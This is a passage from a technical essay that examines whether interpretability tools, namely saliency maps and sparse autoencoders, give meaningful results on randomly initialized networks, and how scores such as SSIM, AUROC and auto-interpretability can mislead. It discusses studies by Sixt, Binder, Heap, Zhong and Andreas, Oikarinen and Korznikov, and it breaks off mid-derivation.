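Other methods fail for a different reason, which Sixt and colleagues found by looking at how the layers combine. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods that start with the class score and hand it back from layer to layer. Each neuron divides its share, called relevance, among the neurons that fed into it. In a widely used version called the $z^+$ rule, only positive contributions count. If neuron $i$ receives activation $h_j$ through weight $w_{ij}$, then the share that goes to $j$ is

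$$\frac{\max(w_{ij}h_j,\,0)}{\sum_k \max(w_{ik}h_k,\,0)}.$$

The shares for each layer form a matrix $Z_l$, and the map is the product $Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n v$, where $v$ contains the class score. These matrices have no negative entries, and long products of such matrices tend toward rank one. The map then looks nearly the same whichever class it is meant to explain, apart from its scale.

Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix,

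$$Z = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the explanation for "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first neuron, (1, 0), the relevance becomes (0.67, 0.33) after one layer, (0.56, 0.44) after two and (0.506, 0.494) after four. If the explanation for "dog" starts with all the relevance on the second neuron, (0, 1), it becomes (0.494, 0.506) after four layers, which is almost the same as the explanation for "cat" even though the two had no overlap at the start.

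In general, the columns of a non-negative matrix are arrows within a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix mixes these arrows in positive proportions, so the results stay inside the cone, and under fairly mild conditions the cone gets narrower each time. In the limit only one direction is left. The product then has rank one, which means it has the form $C=c\gamma^{T}$, and

$$Cv = (\gamma\cdot v)\,c$$

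for every $v$. Whatever class one asks about, the result is the same map $c$ multiplied by a number, and this number disappears when one rescales the map for display. At most it can reverse the map's sign, which Sixt and colleagues did sometimes observe when they randomized the last layer.

The plain gradient is also a product of matrices, but these can have negative entries. Such a matrix can rotate two arrows by the same angle, which keeps them as far apart as they were, so the cone doesn't have to narrow.

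Sixt and colleagues tested many methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. In a photograph containing a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the $z^+$ maps for the two animals were virtually identical. They also replaced the relevance at a high layer with two different random vectors, sent both back down, and measured the cosine similarity between them. It reached at least 0.99 in at least some of the networks for every method except DeepLIFT and a version of LRP equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input. One LRP variant with large negative weights converged less strongly on VGG-16. In the cascading test, the converging methods still gave similar maps after the randomization reached the convolutional layers.

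DeepLIFT provides the best evidence that Sixt and colleagues have found the right cause. It passes relevance back in much the same way as the methods that converge, but lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When the researchers removed only this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, as the theory predicted.

The convergence that the theorem describes is slower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones, because filters at distant positions don't overlap. Sixt and colleagues have only a partly empirical explanation for PatternAttribution, one of the failing methods. The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, whose extra condition makes the backward pass nonlinear. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a theory with milder assumptions that covers both guided backpropagation and LRP.

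Sixt and colleagues also note that a map that ignores the later layers can still be useful for some purposes. For example, in brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, small local features are enough to predict the disease, and there is usually no competing object in the image. But the map can't show how the network weighed those features, because that happens in the later layers.

### What randomization leaves in place

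Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop LRP, object to step 1. Cascading randomization starts at the top, so the lower layers stay intact for most of the test. At such a stage, the network is $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the part that is still trained and $g$ is the random part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, then neither does $g(\phi(x))$, whatever $g$ is. A correct map must give that pixel an importance near zero both before and after the randomization, so the two maps ought to be somewhat similar.

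Binder and colleagues randomized the weights above layer 12 in VGG-16 and computed LRP maps. A lake's surface and a stretch of grass were unimportant before the randomization and stayed unimportant with all five sets of random weights. Binder and colleagues also argue that channels with large activations are likely to strongly influence the output even when the weights above them are random.

The point is stronger for networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer and add them back in afterwards. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, which has many skip connections, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes were still clearly correlated with the original scores. The network was still doing much the same thing, so a good explanation should not have changed much.

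This is a convincing objection to treating any similarity after partial randomization as a failure. The $z^+$ rule still fails, because it gave the same map for the cat and the spaniel in a fully trained network, with no randomization involved. Maps for two classes can share the pixels that the network ignores, but they should not agree about everything else too.

Binder and colleagues also argue in favor of the methods that fail the randomization test. In an occlusion test, researchers cover parts of an image in the order the map ranks them and measure how far the class score falls. Binder and colleagues covered the parts with patches from a blurred copy of the image and found that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better than the plain gradient, the gradient times the input, and integrated gradients. Yet those last three methods did better under randomization.

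The results may differ because the two tests measure different things. If an image contains only one object, hiding it lowers the score of the correct class, even if the map would have been the same for every other class. A method that reliably marks the object could therefore do well on occlusion without explaining the network's choice. Guided backpropagation did badly on another test, cited by Sixt and colleagues, in which researchers remove the pixels that a map marks as important and then retrain the network from scratch. Integrated gradients did equally badly, and both methods were worse than a random baseline.

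### Similarity scores that reward noise

Binder and colleagues' other main objection concerns step 3. For each patch of two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies two factors. The first compares the patch averages and is 1 when they are equal. The second compares the patterns within the patch:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)+\epsilon}{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is close to zero and so is the score. In a randomization test a low score counts as a success, so pure noise does extremely well.

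Noise can also make a partly noisy method seem more sensitive to what the network learned. Suppose a map combines an outline and noise, each with a variance of 0.5, and randomizing the network completely changes the noise but not the outline. If the averages are equal and the constant is negligible, the SSIM between the original and randomized maps is 0.5. A method that produced the same outline without noise would score 1, although the readable part of both maps is equally fixed.

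Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of the plain gradient's advantage in the 2018 experiments may come from how similarity was measured. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can't rank methods, because nobody can tell how much of a low score comes from the randomized weights and how much from noise. The objection applies less to methods that fail the test, because noise lowers the score and can't make two different maps look alike.

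*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two repairs. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise, so that more of the change in score comes from the weights. Efficient MPRT measures the map's complexity before and after a full randomization, which should increase it, instead of comparing the two maps directly. This avoids SSIM and similar measures, as well as the problem of partly trained networks.

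Hedström and colleagues reported that both variants made the test more reliable, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) developed them further. But Efficient MPRT, unlike the original test, measures whether maps become more complex after randomization. Guided backpropagation recovers more of a photograph from a random VGG-16 than from a trained one, so its maps could well become more complex. It might then pass Efficient MPRT even though its maps barely depend on the class.

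### The test in current use

The core of the 2018 result holds up. Several popular methods produce maps that barely depend on the later layers, which turn features into an answer. For guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule, this conclusion no longer rests on similarity scores. It follows from how the methods work, and comparing a trained network's maps for two different classes also shows it. These methods are therefore at fault, at least when someone uses them to find out why a network chose one class over another.

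The broader conclusions are weaker, because guided backpropagation does depend on at least part of the network, and the experiments don't justify ranking methods by how far their scores fall.

Recent surveys tend to look for the cause of a failure in the method's assumptions. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) link failed sanity checks and several other problems to the mathematical choices behind each method, such as its rule for passing relevance back through the network. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report these alongside the attribution map. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing trained networks with random ones for all kinds of interpretability methods, but calls fixing the failures this exposes "a low bar".

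The cascading test has become a routine check for new methods. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) presents it as a test of whether a method is sensitive to the model's parameters, and reports that the correlation between its maps falls as more of a ResNet-18 is randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) goes further, taking the low similarity after randomization to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Low similarity can't support that conclusion, because maps of pure noise would also have low similarity.

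## The view that the tools report structure that is there

The second reading is that an SAE trained on a random network is working correctly. An SAE describes activations, and a random network's activations may contain the kind of structure that SAEs are built to detect. Heap and colleagues allow for this when they mention a random network's "simple, inherent computation". If so, a good score on a random network is accurate and not a sign of a fault in the SAE.

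Defenders of this reading have to explain why the activations of a network that has learned nothing would each be made up of a few nameable features. The simplest explanation is that the features are already in the input and random weights don't destroy them.

### Why random weights keep a sparse code

SAEs assume that activations have the form

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, $z$ lists how strongly each feature is active (mostly zeros), and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. If a layer multiplies such an input by a weight matrix $W$, the result is

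$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The list $z$ is unchanged, so every feature is active on the same inputs and at the same strength. Each feature's direction changes from $d_j$ to $Wd_j$, and the noise covariance changes from $\Sigma$ to $W\Sigma W^T$. The equation holds for any matrix $W$, whether its entries come from training or from a random number generator.

For example, let three features in a plane have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and let

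$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -2\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new directions are (1, 3), (−2, 1) and (1, −4). If the first feature is active at strength 2 and the second at strength 1, the input is (2, 1), and $W$ turns it into (0, 7). This equals 2 × (1, 3) + 1 × (−2, 1), so the strengths are still 2 and 1. Any description that predicts when the first feature is active before the multiplication predicts it equally well afterwards.

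An SAE may still be unable to find the code, because the new directions have to stay well separated. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) sends both of the first two directions to (1, 2), so no method could tell those features apart. In the example, the directions do stay well separated, with the cosines between the pairs going from 0, −0.71 and −0.71 to 0.14, −0.84 and −0.65.

In two dimensions that is partly luck, but in thousands of dimensions it is almost certain. Let $W$ have $m$ rows $w_i$ of independent normal entries with variance $1/m$. For two vectors $a$ and $b$ of length one,

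$$(Wa)\cdot(Wb) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}(w_i\cdot a)(w_i\cdot b).$$

Each term averages $a\cdot b/m$, so the sum averages $a\cdot b$, and the errors of the individual terms mostly cancel. The typical error in the cosine is at most about $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.71 for two rows and 0.016 for 4,096 rows, the size of an activation in Pythia-6.9B. An SAE with 262,144 latents has 34 billion pairs of directions, and the largest error among them should be only about 0.1.

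### What a ReLU changes

Networks also apply a nonlinear step such as a ReLU, and then the derivation is no longer exact. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, calculated the effect on angles. If two inputs are at an angle $\theta$ (in radians), then after a wide random layer with a ReLU the cosine between them is approximately

$$\cos\theta + \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\sin\theta - \theta\cos\theta\right).$$

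The second term is never negative, so the layer reduces the angle between inputs. The cosine between two inputs at 60 degrees rises from 0.50 to 0.61, and the cosine between two inputs at right angles rises from 0 to 0.32. However, if one pair of inputs is closer in angle than another, it still is after the layer.

Giryes and his co-authors also made the stronger claim that a random layer shrinks the distance between similar points more than the distance between dissimilar ones, which would help to sort inputs into classes. Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, found a sign error in the proof. With the sign corrected, the layer shrinks distances less when the angle between points is small. Squared distances fall to between a quarter and a half of their original value, and close neighbours stay nearest to a half. The correction doesn't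 affect the angle formula. A random layer therefore passes on a distorted version of the input's geometry, but it doesn't sort inputs into classes as a trained classifier does.

Another theorem by Giryes and colleagues, which the correction doesn't concern, is directly relevant to SAEs. They prove that one can approximately recover a random layer's input from its output, and that this takes fewer neurons when the input has simple structure. If each input combines $k$ out of $L$ possible directions, the number of neurons has to be large compared with $k\log(L/k)$. For 32 active directions out of 262,144, that quantity is about 288, which suggests that 4,096 neurons are enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it leaves a constant unspecified.

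### Why a random transformer still "knows" the token at layer 20

Many random layers in a row would be a problem for this argument, because all inputs look much alike deep in a plain stack of such layers. For two inputs that start at right angles, applying the angle formula once per layer gives a cosine of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three and about 0.87 after ten.

A transformer is not a plain stack, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. After $n$ layers the activation is

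$$h_n = e + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n,$$

where $e$ is the token's embedding and the $u$'s are the updates. No layer ever multiplies the $e$ in this sum by anything. Suppose the updates point in unrelated directions and each is as long as the embedding itself. After 28 layers, the cosine between the activation and the embedding is $1/\sqrt{29}$, or 0.19. That is small, but it is still 12 times the typical cosine of 0.016 between unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions, so a latent that points along $e$ can detect the token easily.

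Real updates are related to the embedding. A token tends to cause similar updates each time it appears, which makes it easier to identify, but attention makes this harder by mixing in information from other tokens.

At the start of the network, each activation is one of roughly 50,000 embeddings, so the sparse code is as simple as it could be, with exactly one active entry in $z$. The single-token latents deep in the randomized versions of Pythia-6.9B still follow this code. Heap and colleagues show one from layer 20 of the fully re-randomized version that is active on the token "Stark". Its passages mention an orchestra from Starkville in Mississippi, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and the superhero Tony Stark. These share only those five letters, as one would expect from a network that has learned no meanings.

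The language model Llama described this latent as nouns for people or entities that have authority over something. The description is wrong, but the SAE found a real and consistent pattern, so any mistake here came from Llama.

### Tests on artificial features

Heap and colleagues also studied toy data, for which they knew the true features. They began with three features in two dimensions and drew each feature's strength from a Lomax distribution, which produces many small values and a few very large ones. With their settings, half of the strengths are above 1 and one in a hundred is above 99. One feature is often much stronger than the other two, so the plotted points spread out along three arms, one for each feature.

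They sent 10,000 such points through a small random network with two layers of weights and a ReLU between them. The arms were still visible in the output, even though the network was nonlinear. Fewer points lay between the arms than before, which suggests that a random network might sharpen sparse structure as well as keep it.

A larger experiment tested whether an SAE could find the true directions of 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. The measure was the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest SAE direction, averaged over all the features. With enough latents and a suitable sparsity penalty, the average was close to 1. It was lower when the penalty was much too weak or too strong.

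This is good evidence that an SAE can find real features when they exist. However, Heap and colleagues could only run this check on the data before it entered the random network, because they didn't know what the right directions would be afterwards. They had to assess the output indirectly, by measuring how much of the variance an SAE explains at a given level of sparsity. The preservation argument has strong mathematical support for a single matrix, but nobody has confirmed it by matching features in the output of a nonlinear network.

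The control for the indirect measure was Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the toy data. Before either passed through the random network, SAEs did much better on the toy data than on the noise, as expected. Afterward, the gap was unexpectedly much smaller, because the noise had become easier to reconstruct sparsely too.

They repeated the experiment with GloVe vectors, which represent words as numbers computed from how often the words occur near each other. Even before passing through a random network, the real vectors and matching noise differed less than in the toy data. Both again became easier to reconstruct after passing through the network. This experiment used one random seed, whereas the toy-data experiment used ten.

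### Keeping structure and creating it

If random networks make even noise look sparser, they must do more than pass on structure from the input. In the toy network, an obvious candidate for the source is the hidden layer, where a ReLU sets about half of the 1,024 neurons to zero for any input. The output is a sum of the columns of the second weight matrix, each multiplied by the value of one hidden neuron. This has the form $Dz$, with that matrix as the dictionary and the hidden neurons as the features. The structure is real, but the network created it, and it would be there for any input. It is also not very sparse, since around 500 of the 1,024 neurons are active at once.

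Another possible explanation is that random matrices stretch some directions more than others. If 90% of the variance in some data lies along a single line, two latents, one for each end of the line, are enough to explain that 90%, even when the data contain no features. Heap and colleagues' measure for the output can't separate this effect from superposition. A control that matched the output's covariance, rather than only the input's mean and standard deviation, would have helped.

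For the second reading, it matters whether the network kept the structure from its input or created it, because we would learn about different things from each. Kept structure was already in the text, and people have words for much of that. Created structure depends on the architecture and the random numbers drawn, and people have no particular reason to have a name for the inputs that happen to activate a random neuron.

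The latents that Llama could describe well therefore probably reflect structure from the text. The poor descriptions in the fresh-noise control fit this, but that network had trained weights, so it can't show what a random transformer would do with noise. Good reconstruction could come from either source, and Heap and colleagues leave open which of the two effects matters more in random transformers.

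### What random transformers can do

There is independent evidence that random weights contain more than noise. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the layers of small transformers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings and the unembedding. The frozen layers couldn't learn, so any processing they did must already have been available at the start.

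The experiments used four tasks. In modular addition, the model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 199. In the needle-in-a-haystack task, it reads a list of markers and values, such as "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4", followed by one of the markers, and must give that marker's value. The other two tasks were adding ten-digit numbers and deciding whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Each accuracy figure is the median on test data over ten runs.

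| Task | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Random layers and embeddings, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 100% | 7.5% | 17.7% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 100% | 26.6% | 27.3% |
| Balanced parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

The wide networks with random layers solved every task. On decimal addition they beat a fully trained LSTM, an older type of network, which scored 53%.

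Some of the mechanisms also resembled ones found in trained language models. On the needle-in-a-haystack task, an attention head in the first layer linked each value to its marker, and a head in the second layer then linked the final marker to the matching value. Researchers call a similar pattern in trained models an induction head. An interpretability tool that reported this pattern would be right, even though nobody trained the weights that carry it out.

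Zhong and Andreas attribute the success to what they call subspace selection. A wide random network does many things in different directions, and the trained embeddings place the input in a small set of directions where the network happens to do something useful. In modular addition, ten directions contained 73% of the variance of the embeddings, compared with 42% in the fully trained model. This would also explain why networks of width 16 mostly failed, since they have few directions available.

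The method has clear limits. On a task of memorizing arbitrary facts, a network with random layers got 4.5% right and a fully trained one got 80.5%. When both kinds learned to write children's stories, a network with random layers and about 10 million trainable weights did roughly as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million. The network with random layers wrote sentences that were mostly grammatical but made little sense. A random transformer of width 512 could imitate other small transformers only if they were very narrow, and its errors rose sharply as their width increased from 12 to 32.

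This evidence supports the second reading only indirectly. The network in the last column of the table is the closest to an ordinary random one, since only its unembedding was trained, and it failed at three of the four tasks. The abilities are accessible only with the right embeddings, and finding those takes training. Heap and colleagues point out that none of their random networks has embeddings trained to suit its random layers. So Zhong and Andreas's results show that a random transformer can contain a real algorithm, but not that the SAE latents in random Pythia models correspond to one.

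*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) removes even the trained embeddings. It proves that a suitable prompt can make a transformer with entirely random weights reproduce a kernel estimator, a classical statistical method that predicts a value by averaging known examples, with more weight on the nearest ones. The prompt has to supply what the trained embeddings supplied before, so ordinary text would not have the same effect.

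### Random networks favour simple functions

Random networks also tend to compute simple functions. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, studied networks that sort strings of $n$ bits into two classes. For a sorting rule picked uniformly from all possible rules, changing the class takes two random bit flips on average. For a wide random ReLU network, it took about $n/3$ flips in their simulations, or around 330 for a string of 1,000 bits.

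The angle formula makes this plausible. A random ReLU layer moves inputs closer together, so two similar strings produce nearly the same output and almost always end up in the same class. "Simple" here means that the output changes slowly as the input changes, so a rule can be easy to state without being simple. For example, a random network will almost never implement the rule "is the number of ones even?", because flipping any single bit changes the answer. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) reports a related bias towards functions that give the same answer for most inputs, even in networks with one hidden layer or none.

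The bias depends on the network's components. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many network designs and measured how quickly the output varied across the input space. Networks with ReLUs gave smooth functions at any depth and with weights of any size. In networks that used sine or tanh functions instead, larger weights and more layers made the output much more irregular. Residual (skip) connections brought the complexity down to some of the lowest levels for every type of network, because they let the input bypass the nonlinear steps.

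Teney and colleagues found a similar bias in an untrained GPT-2. From a single starting token, it generated 100-token sequences that were easier to compress than random ones, and replacing its nonlinear function changed how compressible they were. Most of their experiments used small networks, but the components that favour simplicity, such as residual connections, are standard in transformers.

Image networks have a bias towards natural pictures, which people can use to remove noise from photographs. In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) adjusted a convolutional network with random weights to reproduce one damaged photograph, with no other training data. The network reproduced the natural parts of the picture much faster than the noise, so stopping early gave a cleaned-up version. On a standard set of nine noisy pictures, the best variant scored 31.0 decibels, on a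 scale where higher means closer to the original. Two well-known hand-designed methods scored 31.4 and 30.3.

The method in this experiment fits the weights to the picture, so the result is evidence about the architecture and not about frozen random weights. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* (2019) connects the experiment to random networks by treating the untrained network as a probability distribution over images, one that favours smooth images when the network's design is suitable.

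These results bear on the interpretability scores in two ways. If a latent's activation changes slowly with the input, the latent will tend to be active on similar inputs, and a short description is more likely to cover them. A random network with ReLUs and residual connections also has far more order than a random function, so it is not a neutral baseline. None of these studies measured how well people or language models could describe what the networks did, so the link to auto-interpretability scores is an inference.

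### Does it matter that the structure is not learned?

Even if all this is correct, it is of little help to most people who use SAEs, who want to know what a model has learned, perhaps because they are looking for a dangerous ability. Almost any set of random weights would have passed on the token "Stark", so a latent for it is evidence about English text and about residual streams, but not about this network in particular.

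Defenders of the second reading can accept this and still deny that the tool is at fault. An SAE receives only activations, not the network's weights or history, so it couldn't identify which patterns came from training even in principle. An SAE would be worse at its task if it left out a pattern in the activations because an untrained network would have it too. On this view, a researcher who wants only the learned part has to compare the network with a random one, just as a doctor compares a patient's blood test with the normal range.

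The reply is convincing for SAEs as long as people present them as descriptions of activations. It doesn't work for guided backpropagation, which people offered as an explanation of why a network predicted one class rather than another.

The reply also assumes that the SAE has found the true structure and not merely one of many ways to rebuild the activations. Anyone can check this against the text for latents that follow a single token. Checking is much harder for latents from a random network that are active on several unrelated words, like the one for "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog". These might reflect structure that the random weights created, or they might be an accident of how the SAE divided up the activations.

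In a trained network, both kinds of structure end up in the same dictionary, and nothing marks which is which. Heap and colleagues show a latent from the first layer they examined in the trained Pythia-6.9B that is active on "Security", and one from layer 4 of the step-0 network that is active on "papers". The passages for "papers" are about sandpaper, student essays and vehicle documents, so that latent follows the word regardless of its meaning. The passages for "Security" are all about computer security. The trained network may have learned to pick out that sense, but computer security may also just be the most common context for the capitalized word on the web.

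## The view that the scores and the claims are at fault

On the third reading, an SAE may work properly and the structure it finds in a random network may be real. The mistake is to take a high score as a sign that the network has learned something. The score measures only how well a description predicts when a latent is active, but researchers usually want to make a claim about the network, for instance that training gave it a concept of legal language and that it uses this concept. A latent can be highly predictable even if no such claim is true. The "Stark" latent, for example, would be highly predictable if it had an accurate description.

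This view assumes less than the other two. It requires only that a score can be high for more than one reason, so it can be right whether or not SAEs have serious faults, and however much structure random networks turn out to have.

### How Heap and colleagues changed their conclusion

Heap and colleagues moved towards this view between two versions of the same paper. They released the first in January 2025 under the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In it, they mainly warned that latents that look interpretable don't necessarily mean the SAE has discovered how the model computes. They added that the evaluations might be missing something.

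The ICLR version names the metrics in its title and attributes the result to them. It grants that some latents from trained models "clearly arise from learned computation", but says average scores often can't show whether a given SAE has found such latents. It recommends treating the scores as useful but insufficient, routinely running random baselines, and developing measures of how abstract a latent is.

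Both versions report similar scores, which are consistent with either conclusion. The scores would be similar if SAEs only ever found surface patterns, or if SAEs found learned features in trained networks and surface patterns in random ones, and both scored about the same. The later conclusion has better support, because the latents broaden with depth only in the trained network. The SAEs therefore found different things in the two kinds of network, and the average score didn't reflect the difference.

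### How much a high score should change one's mind

One can put a number on the gap between a good score and good evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of trained networks and 85% of random networks reach a certain score. We receive a network that is equally likely to be trained or random, and it reaches the score. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{trained}\mid\text{high score})}{P(\text{random}\mid\text{high score})} = \frac{0.90}{0.85}\times\frac{0.5}{0.5} \approx 1.06.$$

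The probability that the network is trained has risen from 50% to about 51%. If the network had missed the score, the ratio would have been 0.10/0.15, and the probability would have dropped to 40%, which is a larger change, but still a small one.

Each additional score of the same kind would help only a little. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 53 such scores, and they would have to be independent, which scores computed from the same activations are not.

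On a harder test, 80% of trained networks might pass but only 2% of random ones. Fewer trained networks pass this test, but a pass multiplies the odds by 40 and raises the probability to about 98%. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, and a paper that reports only the result for a trained network leaves out one of them.

The open question is usually whether a single latent reflects something learned. The same arithmetic applies, and a random network gives a rough estimate of how often latents score high when nothing has been learned. In the later layers of Pythia-6.9B, the printed latents from random networks had average fuzzing scores of 0.87 to 0.90, and those from the trained network averaged 0.79. If those averages are representative, a high score there is slight evidence *against* the latent being learned. Each average comes from only eight latents,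 too few to rely on, but they do show that the ratio can be below 1.

### Descriptions that are too broad

Some of the trouble comes from how researchers score a description's predictions. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scoring measures with two simple checks modelled on the randomization tests for saliency maps.

Their opening example is a neuron that is active on pets, so the right description is "pet". The test set has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of the pictures that activate the neuron that a description covers, and it gives both "pet" and "animal" a score of 1. Precision is the share of the covered pictures that activate the neuron, and it gives "pet", "dog" and "cat" a score of 1. Of the three measures, only intersection over union scores "pet" above all the other descriptions.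 It divides the number of pictures that are covered and activate the neuron by the number that do either, which gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33.

The two checks generalize the example. In the missing labels test, Oikarinen and colleagues delete half of the correct description's labels at random, which makes the description too narrow. In the extra labels test, they double the number of labels by adding more at random, which makes it too broad. A measure passes if its score drops noticeably in more than 90% of cases on both tests. Five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and the area under the precision-recall curve.

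AUROC, the measure behind the fuzzing scores of Heap and colleagues, detected missing labels well but failed the extra labels test, because in the experiments it dropped for only 59% of neurons when the description became too broad. Balanced accuracy, which gives active and inactive cases equal weight, failed the same test, dropping for only 54% of neurons. Plain accuracy failed both tests.

The cause is that the neurons are rarely active, and for SAE latents this is much more extreme. Let a latent be active on a fraction $f$ of tokens, and let a description predict activity on all of those tokens but on $m$ times as many in total. For yes-or-no predictions, AUROC is the average of two rates, the share of active tokens correctly called active and the share of inactive tokens correctly called inactive. Here that is

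$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + 1 - \frac{(m-1)f}{1-f}\right) = 1 - \frac{(m-1)f}{2(1-f)}.$$

The SAEs for Pythia-6.9B had 262,144 latents with 32 active at a time, so the average latent was active on one token in 8,192. If a description were ten times too broad, nine out of ten of its predictions of activity would be wrong. Its AUROC would still be 0.9995 if we drew the inactive tokens at random, but its intersection over union would be 0.1.

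Errors of this kind do occur. Llama's descriptions of the latents for "small" and for the names of actresses were both too broad.

Many pipelines also pick half of their test cases from the passages where the latent is most active. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this makes even a good measure unreliable. Correlation passed both tests when they sampled cases evenly, but it failed the extra labels test when they oversampled the most active passages, because the evaluation then comes close to measuring recall.

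Their tests used ordinary neurons and probes with known labels, and they regard passing as a minimum requirement. Overly broad descriptions inflate the scores of trained and random networks alike, so a stricter measure wouldn't necessarily separate the two. The ampersand latent from a random network is correctly described and deserves a perfect score on all of these measures. A better measure would score the description more accurately but still wouldn't provide evidence that the network had learned anything.

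### Randomizing the tool

Korznikov and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. They left the language model trained and randomized parts of the SAE. If a score shows that an SAE has learned meaningful features, it should fall sharply for an SAE that was unable to learn them. They built three handicapped versions:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Training can adjust only the encoder, which decides when each latent is active.
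- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions. They can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each latent. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They trained all versions on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B. They used three scores besides explained variance.

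The first was an auto-interpretability score for 200 latents per SAE. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a description of each latent and then judged whether each of 100 passages activated it, which half of them did. The score is the share of correct judgments, so guessing gives 0.5.

The second was sparse probing. For a concept such as sentiment, the researcher finds the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a simple classifier on that latent alone. Guessing gives 0.5 here too.

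The third was causal editing, tested with RAVEL. The researcher encodes the word "Paris" with the SAE, replaces some latent values with those for "Tokyo", and lets the language model continue from the altered activation. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about the city, such as the language people speak in it. The score is the average of the success rates for changing the one fact and preserving the others.

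According to the abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures come from different baselines, which the table lists separately. Its results are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest latent values across a batch of inputs, with 160 active latents. Each number is an average over three runs.

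| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder matches the fully trained SAE in causal editing, and the frozen decoder matches it in probing, but no single baseline does well on everything. The frozen decoder leaves 43% of the variance unexplained, almost three times as much as the fully trained SAE. With JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, the frozen decoder explains 58% of the variance and the frozen encoder 61%, again well below the trained version's 85%.

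The interpretability match also comes from the soft-frozen decoder, whose encoder is free to learn. An auto-interpretability score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. So one should roughly expect a good score from an SAE with a trained encoder, even if its directions are nearly random. When the encoder is random and frozen, the score drops sharply, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7, which counts in favour of the score. It is still interesting that any of those latents do well, since Korznikov and colleagues found recognizable themes in some of the best ones.

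Their significance tests are also evidence against a match. They ran 30 comparisons for each score, covering all three layers. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for probing and in 20 for causal editing. The gap was not significant in the other 19 probing and editing comparisons, but with three runs per SAE, the tests could easily miss a real gap.

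Causal editing has a further problem that supports the third reading. The score averages success at changing one fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that changes nothing should score near 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one of the SAEs with a frozen decoder failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and a probing score of exactly 0.5. It still got 0.485 for causal editing, while the fully trained SAE of the same type got 0.527. In layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51. In two of the three layers, then, even the trained SAEs barely beat an SAE that had collapsed. A tie in those layers is evidence that the score is uninformative, not that random directions work well.

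### How random the random directions are

The soft-frozen decoder is the baseline that comes closest to the trained SAE, and it is also the least random of the three. A direction $d$ of length one with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction $d_0$ has the form

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u,$$

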